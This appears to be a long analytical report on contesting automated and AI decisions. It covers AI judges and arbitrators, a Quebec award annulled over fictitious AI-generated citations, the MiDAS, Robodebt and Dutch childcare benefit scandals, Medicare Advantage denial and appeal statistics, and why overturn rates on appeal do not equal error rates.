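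Newer models did not always keep more of their verdicts under pressure. Across all the kinds of pressure, GPT-5 kept 42%, GPT-5.2 kept 70% and GPT-5.4 kept 59%. The researchers had switched off extended reasoning in the OpenAI and Anthropic models, which may have made them easier to sway. They also did not test people under the same pressure for comparison.

An adjudicator who never changed its mind would be no better, since a hearing is pointless unless the decider can be persuaded. The trouble starts when the better advocate wins whatever the merits. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured this with 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales on which the original judges had disagreed. Four AI models of varying skill wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model set-ups acted as judge. The researchers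 assigned the advocates to sides at random, so a judge whom their skill did not affect would have let each win about half the time. For any two advocates:

persuadability = difference between their numbers of wins ÷ (2 × number of trials)

A score of 0 means the advocates did equally well, and 0.25 means one of them won 75% of the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to just over 90% of trials, depending on the judge. With the largest commercial models as judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1), it won about 66 to 79% of trials. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest score, but a low score is not always a good sign. Suttle and Lillis found evidence that some models score low because they cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one.

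This gives repeat players another advantage. An insurer can pay for the best AI advocate and tune it over thousands of appeals, while a claimant may use a free chatbot. A dispute platform could reduce this advantage by giving both sides the same drafting help, or by asking fixed questions as the Michigan traffic courts did.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large non-profit provider of arbitration, made an AI arbitrator available on 3 November 2025. It handles two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. Parties have to opt in, and anyone who does not gets the ordinary procedure (AAA-ICDR, 2025).

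*AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026) describes a process in which one side files a claim through the platform and the other responds. The AI system extracts the claims, organises the submissions and writes a summary, and the parties check that it has understood them. The system then drafts an award based on the evidence and the law. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises or rejects it if necessary, and signs the final award.

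Organisations that make automated decisions could copy the parties' check at little cost. Unlike Jasmine Ault in her dispute with Meta, people could then point out that a machine had misread their appeal before they lost, instead of having to work out afterwards what went wrong.

The AAA estimates that its system will make cases 20 to 25% faster and 35 to 45% cheaper. Gorer, writing almost seven months after the launch, gives these estimates but no results from completed cases. Even if the estimates are right, the need for a human signature limits the savings. If cost follows reviewers' hours, a 45% saving would reduce the number of full-time reviewers needed for a million 20-minute contests from 208 to about 115, which may still be too many for an organisation that cannot afford 208.

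The AAA's approach to training data may also work badly in other settings. The AAA trained its system on its own construction awards and on examples that experts had labelled. Gorer warns that such a system may repeat tendencies in past awards, which outsiders often cannot examine because the awards are confidential. The AAA's arbitrators were neutral between the two companies, whereas an insurer that trained a system on its own past appeals would be using rulings made by one of the parties.

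### An award that a Quebec court set aside

Centre de Santé Osman, which runs a care home in Quebec, claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority for beds it had made available without pay for 23 months. The authority replied that the claim was too late. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, heard both sides for half a day and dismissed the claim in August 2025. To support his legal reasoning, he cited five sources that did not exist: an article, three court decisions and an arbitration award.

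In April 2026, Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitral award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). It was the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award over AI-generated reasoning, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026).

Sheehan annulled the award on a narrow ground. Quebec courts cannot annul an award because it is wrong, and the law does not list the use of AI as a reason to annul one. But the parties had chosen Jeanniot and were entitled to a decision from him. Sheehan inferred from the fictitious sources that Jeanniot had probably delegated his authority and failed to check the result. Because those sources were central to the reasoning, a proper check might have led Jeanniot to reconsider. Sheehan added that minor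 uses of AI, or mistakes on less important points, might not justify annulment.

The parties then had 60 days to pick a new arbitrator. Nearly 21 months had passed since Osman's side gave formal notice of the dispute, and no arbitrator had yet considered whether the authority owed the money.

The ruling protects what the parties agreed to, which limits its use elsewhere. Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* points out that parties who agree to let AI decide may have very little room to annul the award. That seems reasonable for two construction firms. But a platform or lender writes its own terms and could have customers accept an AI adjudicator when they open an account. Those customers would need to rely on consumer or data protection law, because the Quebec reasoning might not help them.

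### Nominal and real human review

Jeanniot's award followed a hearing and carried a human signature. The losing side could expose the problem because anyone can look up a citation. If an AI system had instead overlooked a document or given too much weight to a letter, the award would have looked normal.

Reviewers tend to trust machines too much, which Gorer calls automation bias. The Quebec Superior Court gives another reason for concern, quoting an earlier judgment that people often discover their first impression was mistaken only when they try to write down reasons for it. Even a conscientious arbitrator loses this check when editing a finished draft.

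Organisations could design the work to counter this. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that the interface affects how judges use material from a language model. For example, reviewers could see the evidence and give a provisional view before they see the AI's draft. This takes longer, so an organisation might do it only for a sample of cases or when the stakes are high.

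A regulator could not tell real review from nominal review just from records of how often reviewers change the draft, because a low rate could mean good drafts or inattentive reviewers. Planting drafts with known mistakes would show which. If an organisation added 100 such drafts to a queue of 10,000 and its reviewers corrected 20 of them, the review would be catching about a fifth of such errors. Someone would have to remove the other 80 before they reached a claimant.

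### Mistakes that the decider and the reviewer share

A careful reviewer can still miss an error for the same reason that the first system made it. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a reviewer catches 80% of a system's errors when its own mistakes are unrelated to the system's. Now suppose that it has the same blind spot as the system for half of those errors and catches none of them. It catches 80% of the other half, or 40% overall:

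share caught = share caught outside the blind spot × (1 − share of errors inside it)

Adding a second reviewer of the same kind helps much less than one might expect. In the table, each reviewer catches 80% of the errors outside the blind spot, and the two miss different ones by chance:

| Errors inside the shared blind spot | Caught by one reviewer | Caught by two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 96% |
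| A quarter | 60% | 72% |
| Half | 40% | 48% |
| Three-quarters | 20% | 24% |

None of the tests of AI judges described above measured how large the blind spot is, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Arbel and Hoffman report that differently trained models kept giving the same answer about a hidden term. This is reassuring when the answer is right, but it suggests the models may also make the same mistakes on unusual contracts. But in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, models from different companies disagreed fairly often, so a second model would sometimes reject the first one's decision. An organisation could measure the overlap directly by running its proposed reviewer on decisions that a random audit found to be wrong.

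Human reviewers can also miss the same errors as software. If a lender's system has the wrong income for an applicant and the human reviewer sees only the system's file, both will refuse her. The applicant may be the best person to correct the error, since she can provide a payslip from outside the file. An appeal that lets people add evidence and requires the reviewer to read it should therefore catch more errors than a second review of the same data, whether by a person or an AI.

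### Should AI referee disputes over norms?

Diakopoulos objects to AI referees because the two sides argue over norms as well as facts. He also stresses that someone must have the power to make the operator explain and justify its decision. Courts and other public forums have that power in a way that an operator's own software does not.

Part of his argument is too strong for current models, which often apply existing norms well, as Posner's experiments suggest. In five experiments, *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that at least some models respond to both the text of a rule and its purpose much as people do. If a platform bans threats and a user says that her post quoted a threat made against her, a good model can probably distinguish quoting a threat from making one.

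Models do much worse as a source of norms. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked five AI systems whether someone should break a contract for a more profitable deal if they could fully compensate the other side. On identical facts, GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9%. Newer versions may answer differently, but an organisation would still be choosing a norm when it bought a model, perhaps without realising it. Human judges also disagree about such questions, but each decides only a small share of the cases, while one model could apply the same preference to a million.

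The case for AI referees is that, at this volume, the alternative is often no review. Imagine a million contested decisions, of which 200,000 are wrong, and enough staff to review 50,000 chosen at random. The staff catch 80% of the errors they see. An AI reviewer with a large blind spot looks at all the cases but catches only 40% of the errors. Both wrongly reverse 5% of the correct decisions they review:

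| | Errors corrected | Correct decisions wrongly reversed | Wrong results at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 200,000 |
| Staff review 50,000 cases | 8,000 | 2,000 | 194,000 |
| AI reviews every case | 80,000 | 40,000 | 160,000 |

On these invented numbers, a mediocre AI reviewer does much more good than a small team of careful people. Its advantage over no review would disappear if it wrongly reversed 10% of correct decisions instead of 5%. The AI reviewer would also leave 120,000 people with a wrong decision and a letter saying it had been reviewed. If the organisation then treated the matter as closed, those people might be worse off than if they had been left waiting.

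The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because there are far fewer disputed norms than disputed decisions. If 3,000 applicants object that a lender should not consider postcodes, they all raise the same question, and one well-resourced human panel could answer it for everybody. Software could group such objections, send them to the panel, and apply the ruling to each case. Diakopoulos himself notes growing interest in letting groups contest decisions together. But an operator should not control the grouping alone, because it could split an inconvenient objection across many categories.

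For individual cases, an organisation could let AI reverse a decision in the person's favour but not give the final refusal, so anyone the AI turned down could still ask for a human review. In the example above, the AI reviewer would reverse 120,000 decisions, rightly or wrongly, and staff could review about one in 18 of the remaining 880,000. That would be enough only if most people didn't ask for a human review, and some of those people would have had a good case. Staff could prioritise cases on which several models disagree, since *Jagged Judges* found that these verdicts were the most likely to change under pressure. But the models wouldn't disagree on a case if they all made the same mistake.

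A rule that lets AI grant appeals but not reject them would encourage people to keep arguing until the AI grants the appeal, perhaps using another AI model, so the organisation would need to check a random sample of granted appeals. The rule works better for refunds and benefits, where a mistaken grant costs the organisation money, than for content moderation. If an AI reviewer wrongly restores an abusive post, the person targeted by the post is harmed, so that person also needs a way to reach a human.

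## Case histories of mass automated decisions

Faulty automated systems ran for years in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, even though people there had a right of appeal. When software makes the same mistake thousands of times, some of the people affected will contest it, and their appeals ought to reveal the fault. In the United States, health insurers deny millions of requests for care every year, and few patients appeal, although most who do win.

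### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in late 2013 to decide who qualified for benefits and who had obtained them by fraud. The state designed the $47 million system to run without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). By mid-2015 it had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

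Many of the mistakes arose because the agency spread a person's wages for a quarter evenly over all 13 weeks. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first six weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven. Averaging would show $500 of wages in every week, so an honest claimant would seem to have hidden a job. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. By May 2017, averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals in the agency's review of its fraud findings, according to the State of Michigan (2017).

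The error rate most often quoted for MiDAS is 93%, but it does not cover all 53,633 cases. It comes from a review published in December 2016 and, according to the Associated Press (2017), applies to cases that the computer system had decided. By May 2017, a later review had covered 14,454 of 28,000 cases and reversed 47.5% of those reviewed. It may have included more cases in which employees had played a part.

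A reversal also did not prove that the claimant was honest. The agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often did not. This is the right way to treat an accusation of fraud, but it means the 47.5% includes accusations the state could not prove.

The state auditor found that fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) presents this as a 92% error rate, but it is an overturn rate among appeals, and many people never had a fair chance to appeal. A second audit found that in 2014 the agency had not given people proper notice of the accusations, so they could not appeal in time. The agency also needed to explain better why it had accused them, FOX 17 (2016) reported.

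A successful appeal cleared only the person who brought it, and the software kept running. The agency stopped making automated fraud decisions in August 2015, a few months after claimants and a trade union sued it in federal court. Local journalists had also been reporting on false accusations. The two audits measuring the damage appeared in 2016, after the automated decisions had ended. Two years after the shutdown, the agency was still refunding money, more than $20.8 million in all, according to the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

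### Robodebt and the tribunal decisions that changed nothing

Australia's Department of Human Services made much the same mistake, but averaged income over a longer period. Its Robodebt scheme, which began as a pilot in 2015, looked for welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The software divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 to estimate what they had earned each fortnight.

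A casual worker might have earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half. Averaging her income over the year would show A$500 in every fortnight, so she would appear to owe money. She would need payslips, possibly several years old, to disprove the debt. If she didn't respond, the department could rely on the average and decide against her by default. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the official inquiry, concluded that averaging as the scheme used it was neither accurate nor lawful.

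The scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). People could ask the department to reconsider a debt and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could set the debt aside. The tribunal's decisions were binding, unlike those of the EU's dispute bodies for social media users.

From 2016, tribunal members questioned the legal basis for averaging. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful. The Australian Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a ministerial transcript, reports that the inquiry counted at least 424 cases in which the tribunal had ruled against averaging. That is about one case for every 900 people who paid.

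A tribunal decision bound the department only in the case it decided. The department could have stopped averaging if it thought Carney was right, or appealed to the tribunal's second tier, where the proceedings and ruling would have been public and a loss would have made it very hard to continue. It did neither. The inquiry found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", as quoted in The Canberra Times, and that not appealing had shielded the government from bad publicity. The first-tier decisions were not published, so other people with the same kind of debt could not easily find out that Carney had already ruled on the issue.

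The department could lose at the tribunal with little consequence, because it could cancel the debts of the few people who got there and keep collecting from everyone else. Each claimant got a complete remedy and so had no reason to take the matter further. Only the department had both the power and the information to connect the cases.

Some of those responsible say they did not know about the rulings. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the inquiry that she had not read a key decision, and that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person, though the branch also had other work. The department could have noticed the problem without reading every ruling in full, by counting the reasons for its losses. Averaging would have been near the top of the list. eBay found the cause of its disputes about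 returns in a similar way, by counting what they were about.

Robodebt continued until November 2019, when the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. That month the government also conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, who had received one of the debts. The public court ruling ended a practice that hundreds of tribunal decisions had not stopped.

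The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several meant to stop officials from ignoring tribunal decisions. The government has accepted 56 of them, at least in principle. But in March 2026 Chaney (2026), a member of parliament, was still calling for a law to govern automated decisions in the public service.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Software made few of the harmful decisions in the Dutch childcare benefits affair by itself, though people often describe it as an algorithm scandal. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to choose which benefit applications its employees should check. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that employees received no explanation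 of why the model had scored an application as risky, so they began with a reason for suspicion that they could not check.

A harsh rule then made small mistakes ruinous. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and if they could not prove they had paid their full share, the authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit. A parent who received €10,000 and paid €200 too little of their own share could owe the full €10,000. By a widely used estimate, about 26,000 parents were wrongly accused of fraud, and the state later recognised more victims.

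Parents could object to the tax authority and then go to court, but it is less clear how many did. Those who persisted faced a different problem from the one in Australia, because the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years. It changed its position only in October 2019 and later admitted that it had kept to the strict line for too long. Before the change, parents could get a hearing before independent judges and still lose, because the judges read the law as the authority did. Better software for filing appeals would have sped up these cases without changing the result.

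The National Ombudsman had already criticised the tax authority in 2017 for its treatment of 232 families whose benefits it had stopped, and who had waited far too long for answers to their objections. That year a lawyer inside the authority also advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Neither warning ended the practice. Journalists, two members of parliament and a lawyer for some of the parents kept pressing until the government had to respond. The parliamentary inquiry report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned in January 2021.

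### Denials by US health insurers

Case histories like these can show how contesting fails, but estimating how often it fails requires counts that cover ordinary years and cases. US health insurers have to report some of these counts.

Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. It covered 33 million people in 2024. Its insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve care before the patient receives it. In *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), the health policy research group KFF found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

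That works out to roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, which left about 3.7 million denials in place. Insurers do not report how many denials were made or recommended by software, so these figures describe a system that uses automation and are not limited to automated decisions.

The health department's inspector general looked more closely at care after a hospital stay. It examined requests that 19 insurers handled in June 2024. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) brings the results together, and the last column here multiplies the two before it:

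| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned | Denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |

The overturn rates on appeal range from 36% to 95%, but in every row at least four-fifths of all denials stood. The HHS inspector general's report on nursing facilities, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, says the 95% rate raises concerns about the denials nobody appealed. The share of those that were wrong may differ from 95%, because people choose which denials to appeal.

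The insurer may also reverse a denial for reasons that have little to do with the patient. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's published government quality rating. KFF suggests that an insurer expecting few appeals might prefer to concede them. Some appeals succeed because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time.

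UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing facility denials, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. This is close to eBay's policy of granting every first appeal against a strike, but a denial of care harms patients even if it is later reversed. Denials delayed care by five to six days on average, and many patients pay part of the cost of each extra day in hospital. Patients who didn't appeal got no benefit from the high reversal rate.

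KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives the most recent figures. In 2025, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of appealed denials. The denial rate is about half again as high as the previous year's, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the new figures cover six large insurers with 69% of enrolment, leave out urgent requests and weight each insurer by its number of members.

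Medicare Advantage appeal figures can be compared with those for other kinds of insurance. Insurers reversed 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Unlike Medicare Advantage, neither automatically sends upheld denials to an outside reviewer. The inspector general has suggested that automatic review makes Medicare Advantage insurers review first appeals more carefully. The comparison is only suggestive because the patients and services also differ, but it is consistent with the record of traffic appeals in England and Wales.

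The inspector general also found that insurers denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. An individual patient could hardly have noticed this pattern, because one resident's appeal would have shown only that the insurer had refused one request. To find such patterns routinely, the Medicare agency would need data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor that handled it. The agency is testing more detailed data collection this year and expects to require it from 2027.

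### What the lawsuits have established

In November 2023, patients' families sued UnitedHealth over its use of nH Predict. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed the program, which compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how much care the patient will need. The families say UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement to cut off care. UnitedHealth says the tool guides staff and families and "is not used to make coverage determinations" (quoted in Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025).

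The case is often cited as if it had proved the claims. It has not reached that stage:

| Claim | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Insurance documents said that clinical staff and physicians make the decisions | The surviving contract claims rest on this wording |
| Denials of post-acute care more than doubled after UnitedHealth adopted naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019 | Finding of a Senate investigation, which establishes the timing but not the cause |
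| nH Predict decides coverage in place of physicians | Alleged and denied, and the court has not ruled |
| nH Predict has a 90% error rate | Alleged and denied, and inferred from reversals on appeal |
| Employees who depart from its predictions risk dismissal | Alleged and denied |
| UnitedHealth issues a new denial after a patient wins an appeal | Alleged and denied |

Two of the best-known numbers in the case are weak. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but that figure comes from a study of marketplace plans. The rate for Medicare Advantage in 2024 was 11.5%, more than 50 times higher. The second number, 90%, is the share of appealed denials that were overturned. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) objects that this figure seems to describe the whole market, not the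 company.

High denial rates are not good evidence about nH Predict either. NaviHealth denied 73% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation, but only 14% for skilled nursing facilities. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota accepted in its *Order* (2026) that NaviHealth does not use nH Predict for the first two, so the program did not cause those denials. It may still have shortened stays in nursing facilities, which is the main complaint.

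Medicare patients normally have to complete a four-level appeals process before they can sue. The families had not finished it and said they never could. They allege that UnitedHealth answers a successful appeal with another denial and pays the few claims that get near the end, so that none reaches a judge. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) let the contract claims proceed partly because the appeals would be futile if this were true, which the judge had to assume at that stage. If the families prove it, UnitedHealth will have deliberately settled individual cases in a way that kept its method out of court, a result the Australian department achieved by not appealing.

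Litigation can force an organisation to disclose information that an appeal would not. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how it developed and used nH Predict, the savings it expected and how it evaluated employees. But the company does not have to disclose the data, rules and source code. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* notes that the documents will not be public. Georgetown Law lists 49 major filings from November 2023 to September 2026. The court had still not certified the case as a class action by then, and several of the original patients have died.

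A case against another insurer, Cigna, shows how hard it can be to prove that software was involved. Patients accused it of using a program called PxDx to reject hundreds of thousands of claims without examining them individually. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the judge decided that three plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx after Cigna presented evidence about how it had handled their claims. Other legal claims survived. If Cigna had sent notices stating what part software played in each denial, as Colorado's new law requires for many decisions, these patients would have known at the start whether they had a case.

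### When claimants use AI too

Patients can now use software to draft appeals as well. Services such as Claimable, Counterforce Health and Fight Health Insurance work from a denial letter and the patient's details, and a general chatbot can do much the same. Any success rate advertised for such a tool needs a baseline for comparison. Medicare Advantage patients as a group won 80% of their appeals in 2024.

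The clearest reports of rising volumes come from Britain and Ireland. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) reports that complaints to the Property Ombudsman, which handles disputes with letting and estate agents, were more than 50% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024. AI was one cause, along with greater awareness of rights and changes in tenancy law. Ireland's Data Protection Commission also saw a surge and asked people to "submit something short and to the point" (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*).

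Other evidence consists mostly of impressions. Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026), a summary of a report in the newspaper of that name, quotes a senior Labour Party caseworker who believes AI had some part in half of the emails her office receives. *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* (Lewis, 2026) reports that a Welsh council noticed more complaints that were probably written with AI. Neither the caseworker nor the council can be certain, because the quality of the writing doesn't reliably show whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

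People who answer complaints describe the quality of AI-assisted complaints as mixed. *The five-minute complaint and the five-day investigation* (Buck, 2026) argues that AI helps consumers express legitimate concerns but also produces long, authoritative-looking complaints with little evidence behind them. *How AI is driving more complex pension member complaints* (Bacon and Day, 2026) describes a sharp change in the complaints pension schemes receive. Buck runs an investment firm, and Bacon and Day are lawyers writing for the pensions industry, so all three see complaints from the side that has to answer them. A fairer test would compare how often an ombudsman upholds AI-drafted complaints and other complaints on the same subject.

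Researchers at the Hertie School in Berlin, the Cooperative AI Foundation and GovAI use the term "agentic flooding" for large numbers of AI-made requests to public bodies. TechRadar's headline "Everyone's got a free lawyer" describes the benefit to people with complaints. Before chatbots, the effort of writing a complaint kept numbers down, but it deterred people who were ill, busy or bad at writing, whether or not their complaints were justified.

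An increase in complaints can reduce the number of people who get a remedy. A hypothetical ombudsman receives and decides 20,000 complaints a year and upholds 40% of them, or 8,000. AI then doubles the number of complaints, but only 20% of the extra ones have merit, so 12,000 people now have a good case. If staff still decide 20,000 complaints a year, in order of arrival, they will uphold only about 6,000, and the backlog will grow by 20,000 a year. They would have to work a third faster to help as many people as before. If the extra complaints were as strong as the old ones, the number of remedies would stay the same, but everyone would wait longer.

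An insurer can reduce its own appeals by approving more requests correctly the first time, whereas an ombudsman has little control over how many bad decisions other organisations make. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers would have avoided about four-fifths of their appeals if their first decisions had matched the ones they reached on appeal. Even if patients had contested every denial, the insurers would have had 4.1 million appeals on top of 53 million first decisions. Appeals take longer, but companies that decide most requests within about a day could manage that number. I would therefore worry less about congestion at a large insurer than at a small public body that has to resolve disputes over the insurer's decisions.

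AI-drafted appeals would have helped unevenly in the three benefit scandals. A chatbot could not have helped people in Michigan who did not know they had been accused, or produced an Australian worker's missing payslips. Dutch parents might have made better arguments, but their highest court had already rejected the main one. The appeals would have been most likely to help in Australia, where a chatbot could have told people that averaging was legally doubtful and sent many more of them to the tribunal. Losing 40,000 cases there, rather than the 424 it was able to ignore, would have been expensive for the department.

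Public bodies can accept more complaints without reading ever longer letters. They could have people state on a form which fact or rule they dispute and attach the relevant document, which would leave less room for chatbot-written padding. Deciding an issue shared by many complaints only once would also save work, provided the organisation must then apply the answer to everyone affected, including people who never complained.

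## What disputes can and cannot reveal about an AI system

Engineers and regulators would like to use complaints to learn how often an AI system is wrong, and where. Complaints take them little effort to gather because the people affected look for the errors. But people do not complain at random, so the share of disputed decisions that are overturned can be far from the share of all decisions that are wrong.

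### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. People contest a share *w* of the wrong decisions and a share *r* of the right ones, and reviewers are always correct. Of all decisions, a share *ew* are wrong and contested, and reviewers reverse every one. A share (1 − *e*)*r* are right and contested, and reviewers uphold them. So:

overturn rate = ew ÷ (ew + (1 − e)r)

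The table applies this to a million decisions, 5% of them wrong, when people contest 0.2% of the right ones:

| | People contest 2% of wrong decisions | People contest 0.5% of wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Wrong decisions contested | 1,000 | 250 |
| Right decisions contested | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Overturn rate | 34% | 12% |

The AI's error rate is the same in both columns. A regulator who saw the overturn rate fall from 34% to 12% might conclude that the AI had improved, when the only change was that people with good cases had stopped appealing. An AI that really had cut its error rate from 5% to 1.3% would produce the same 12% if people appealed as before.

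Dividing reversals by upheld decisions shows why the two explanations look alike:

reversals ÷ upheld decisions = (e ÷ (1 − e)) × (w ÷ r)

The number of successful appeals depends on how often the AI system makes mistakes and how often people contest those mistakes. Appeal figures combine these two rates and cannot separate them. The share of contested decisions that are overturned equals the system's error rate only if people contest right and wrong decisions equally often.

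A randomised experiment on Reddit comes close to showing this in practice. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) studied people whom volunteer moderators had banned from r/pics, a community of more than 29 million. For four months, the researchers randomly split those who appealed their bans between the usual process and one that first asked about their behaviour and the community's rules. About 70% of those who got the extra questions gave up. Moderators therefore read only about 30% of these appeals, yet they granted roughly as many as in the other group.

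If the two groups were about the same size, the success rate among appeals that moderators read must have roughly tripled, even though they had not changed how they banned people. The similar number of successes suggests that the questions deterred few people with a good case, although a long form about a medical claim might deter more. Moderators also wanted to know whether a user had reflected on the ban, so they probably granted some appeals to forgive the user, not to correct a mistaken ban.

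### Which disputes reach a decision

Legal scholars have had the same problem with court statistics for decades. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, asked which disputes go to trial instead of settling. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, set out the model and review the evidence since. Each side estimates the plaintiff's chance of winning, and the case goes to trial if the estimates are far enough apart:

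plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate > (cost of trial − cost of settling) ÷ amount at stake

If a trial would cost the two sides together $3,000 more than a settlement and they are arguing over $10,000, their estimates of the claimant's chance of winning must differ by more than 30 percentage points for the case to go to trial.

Large gaps between the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning arise mostly in close cases. In an example from Klerman and Lee, the plaintiff thinks the facts lie exactly on the legal line and estimates a 50% chance. The defendant reads the facts somewhat more favourably to itself and estimates 16%, a gap of 34 points. When the two sides disagree by the same amount about facts far from the line, their estimates differ by only about 2 points, and they settle.

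Priest and Klein predicted that plaintiffs would win about half of all trials, whatever the law said, if both sides had equal amounts at stake and could predict results very accurately. Nearly every study has found a different rate, though those conditions seldom hold. Their more basic claim, that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes, has held up much better. In medical malpractice files that experts reviewed for Studdert and Mello, 10% of claims involving a real medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of claims without one. Klerman found the opposite pattern in thirteenth-century private prosecutions. For a time, judges took jury verdicts even in cases that the parties had settled, and juries convicted 37% of defendants who had settled but 82% of those who had not. Selection can therefore make the win rate at trial higher or lower than it would be across all disputes.

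With automated decisions, most of the selection of cases happens before anyone complains. But some platforms also correct decisions early once a user goes to an outside body, which is similar to settling. If a platform concedes the cases it expects to lose, the outside body mainly reviews cases the platform expects to win and overturns fewer of them, even though the platform's first decisions may be no better.

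Klerman and Lee conclude that Priest and Klein were largely wrong to think that we can infer nothing about the law or the judges from win rates, because under realistic conditions the selection of cases for trial is only partial. The same should be true of appeals against software decisions. If the overturn rate jumps from 12% to 34% in the week after an update, while the notice, the form and the deadline stay the same, the update is the first thing to check.

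### What a count of reversals can prove

In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, avoid part of the selection problem by using appeals to set a minimum for the error rate rather than to estimate it. If a platform reverses 47,000 of a million removals, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, regardless of who appealed or why. A platform that had set itself a 3% limit would know it had missed its target without drawing a sample.

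Reviewers may reverse some decisions out of goodwill or by mistake. In this example, the conclusion fails only if more than 36% of the reversals happened for those reasons (1 − 30,000 ÷ 47,000). The minimum is valid even before all the appeals have arrived, since later ones can only raise it.

The method requires reviewers to apply the same rules to the same evidence as the first decision. That excludes many of the most successful appeals, such as those from motorists who sent proof that they had sold the car, and all of eBay's automatic pardons. The reversals must also come from the same set of decisions they are measured against. A platform that divides this month's reversals by this month's removals may be counting reversals of earlier removals.

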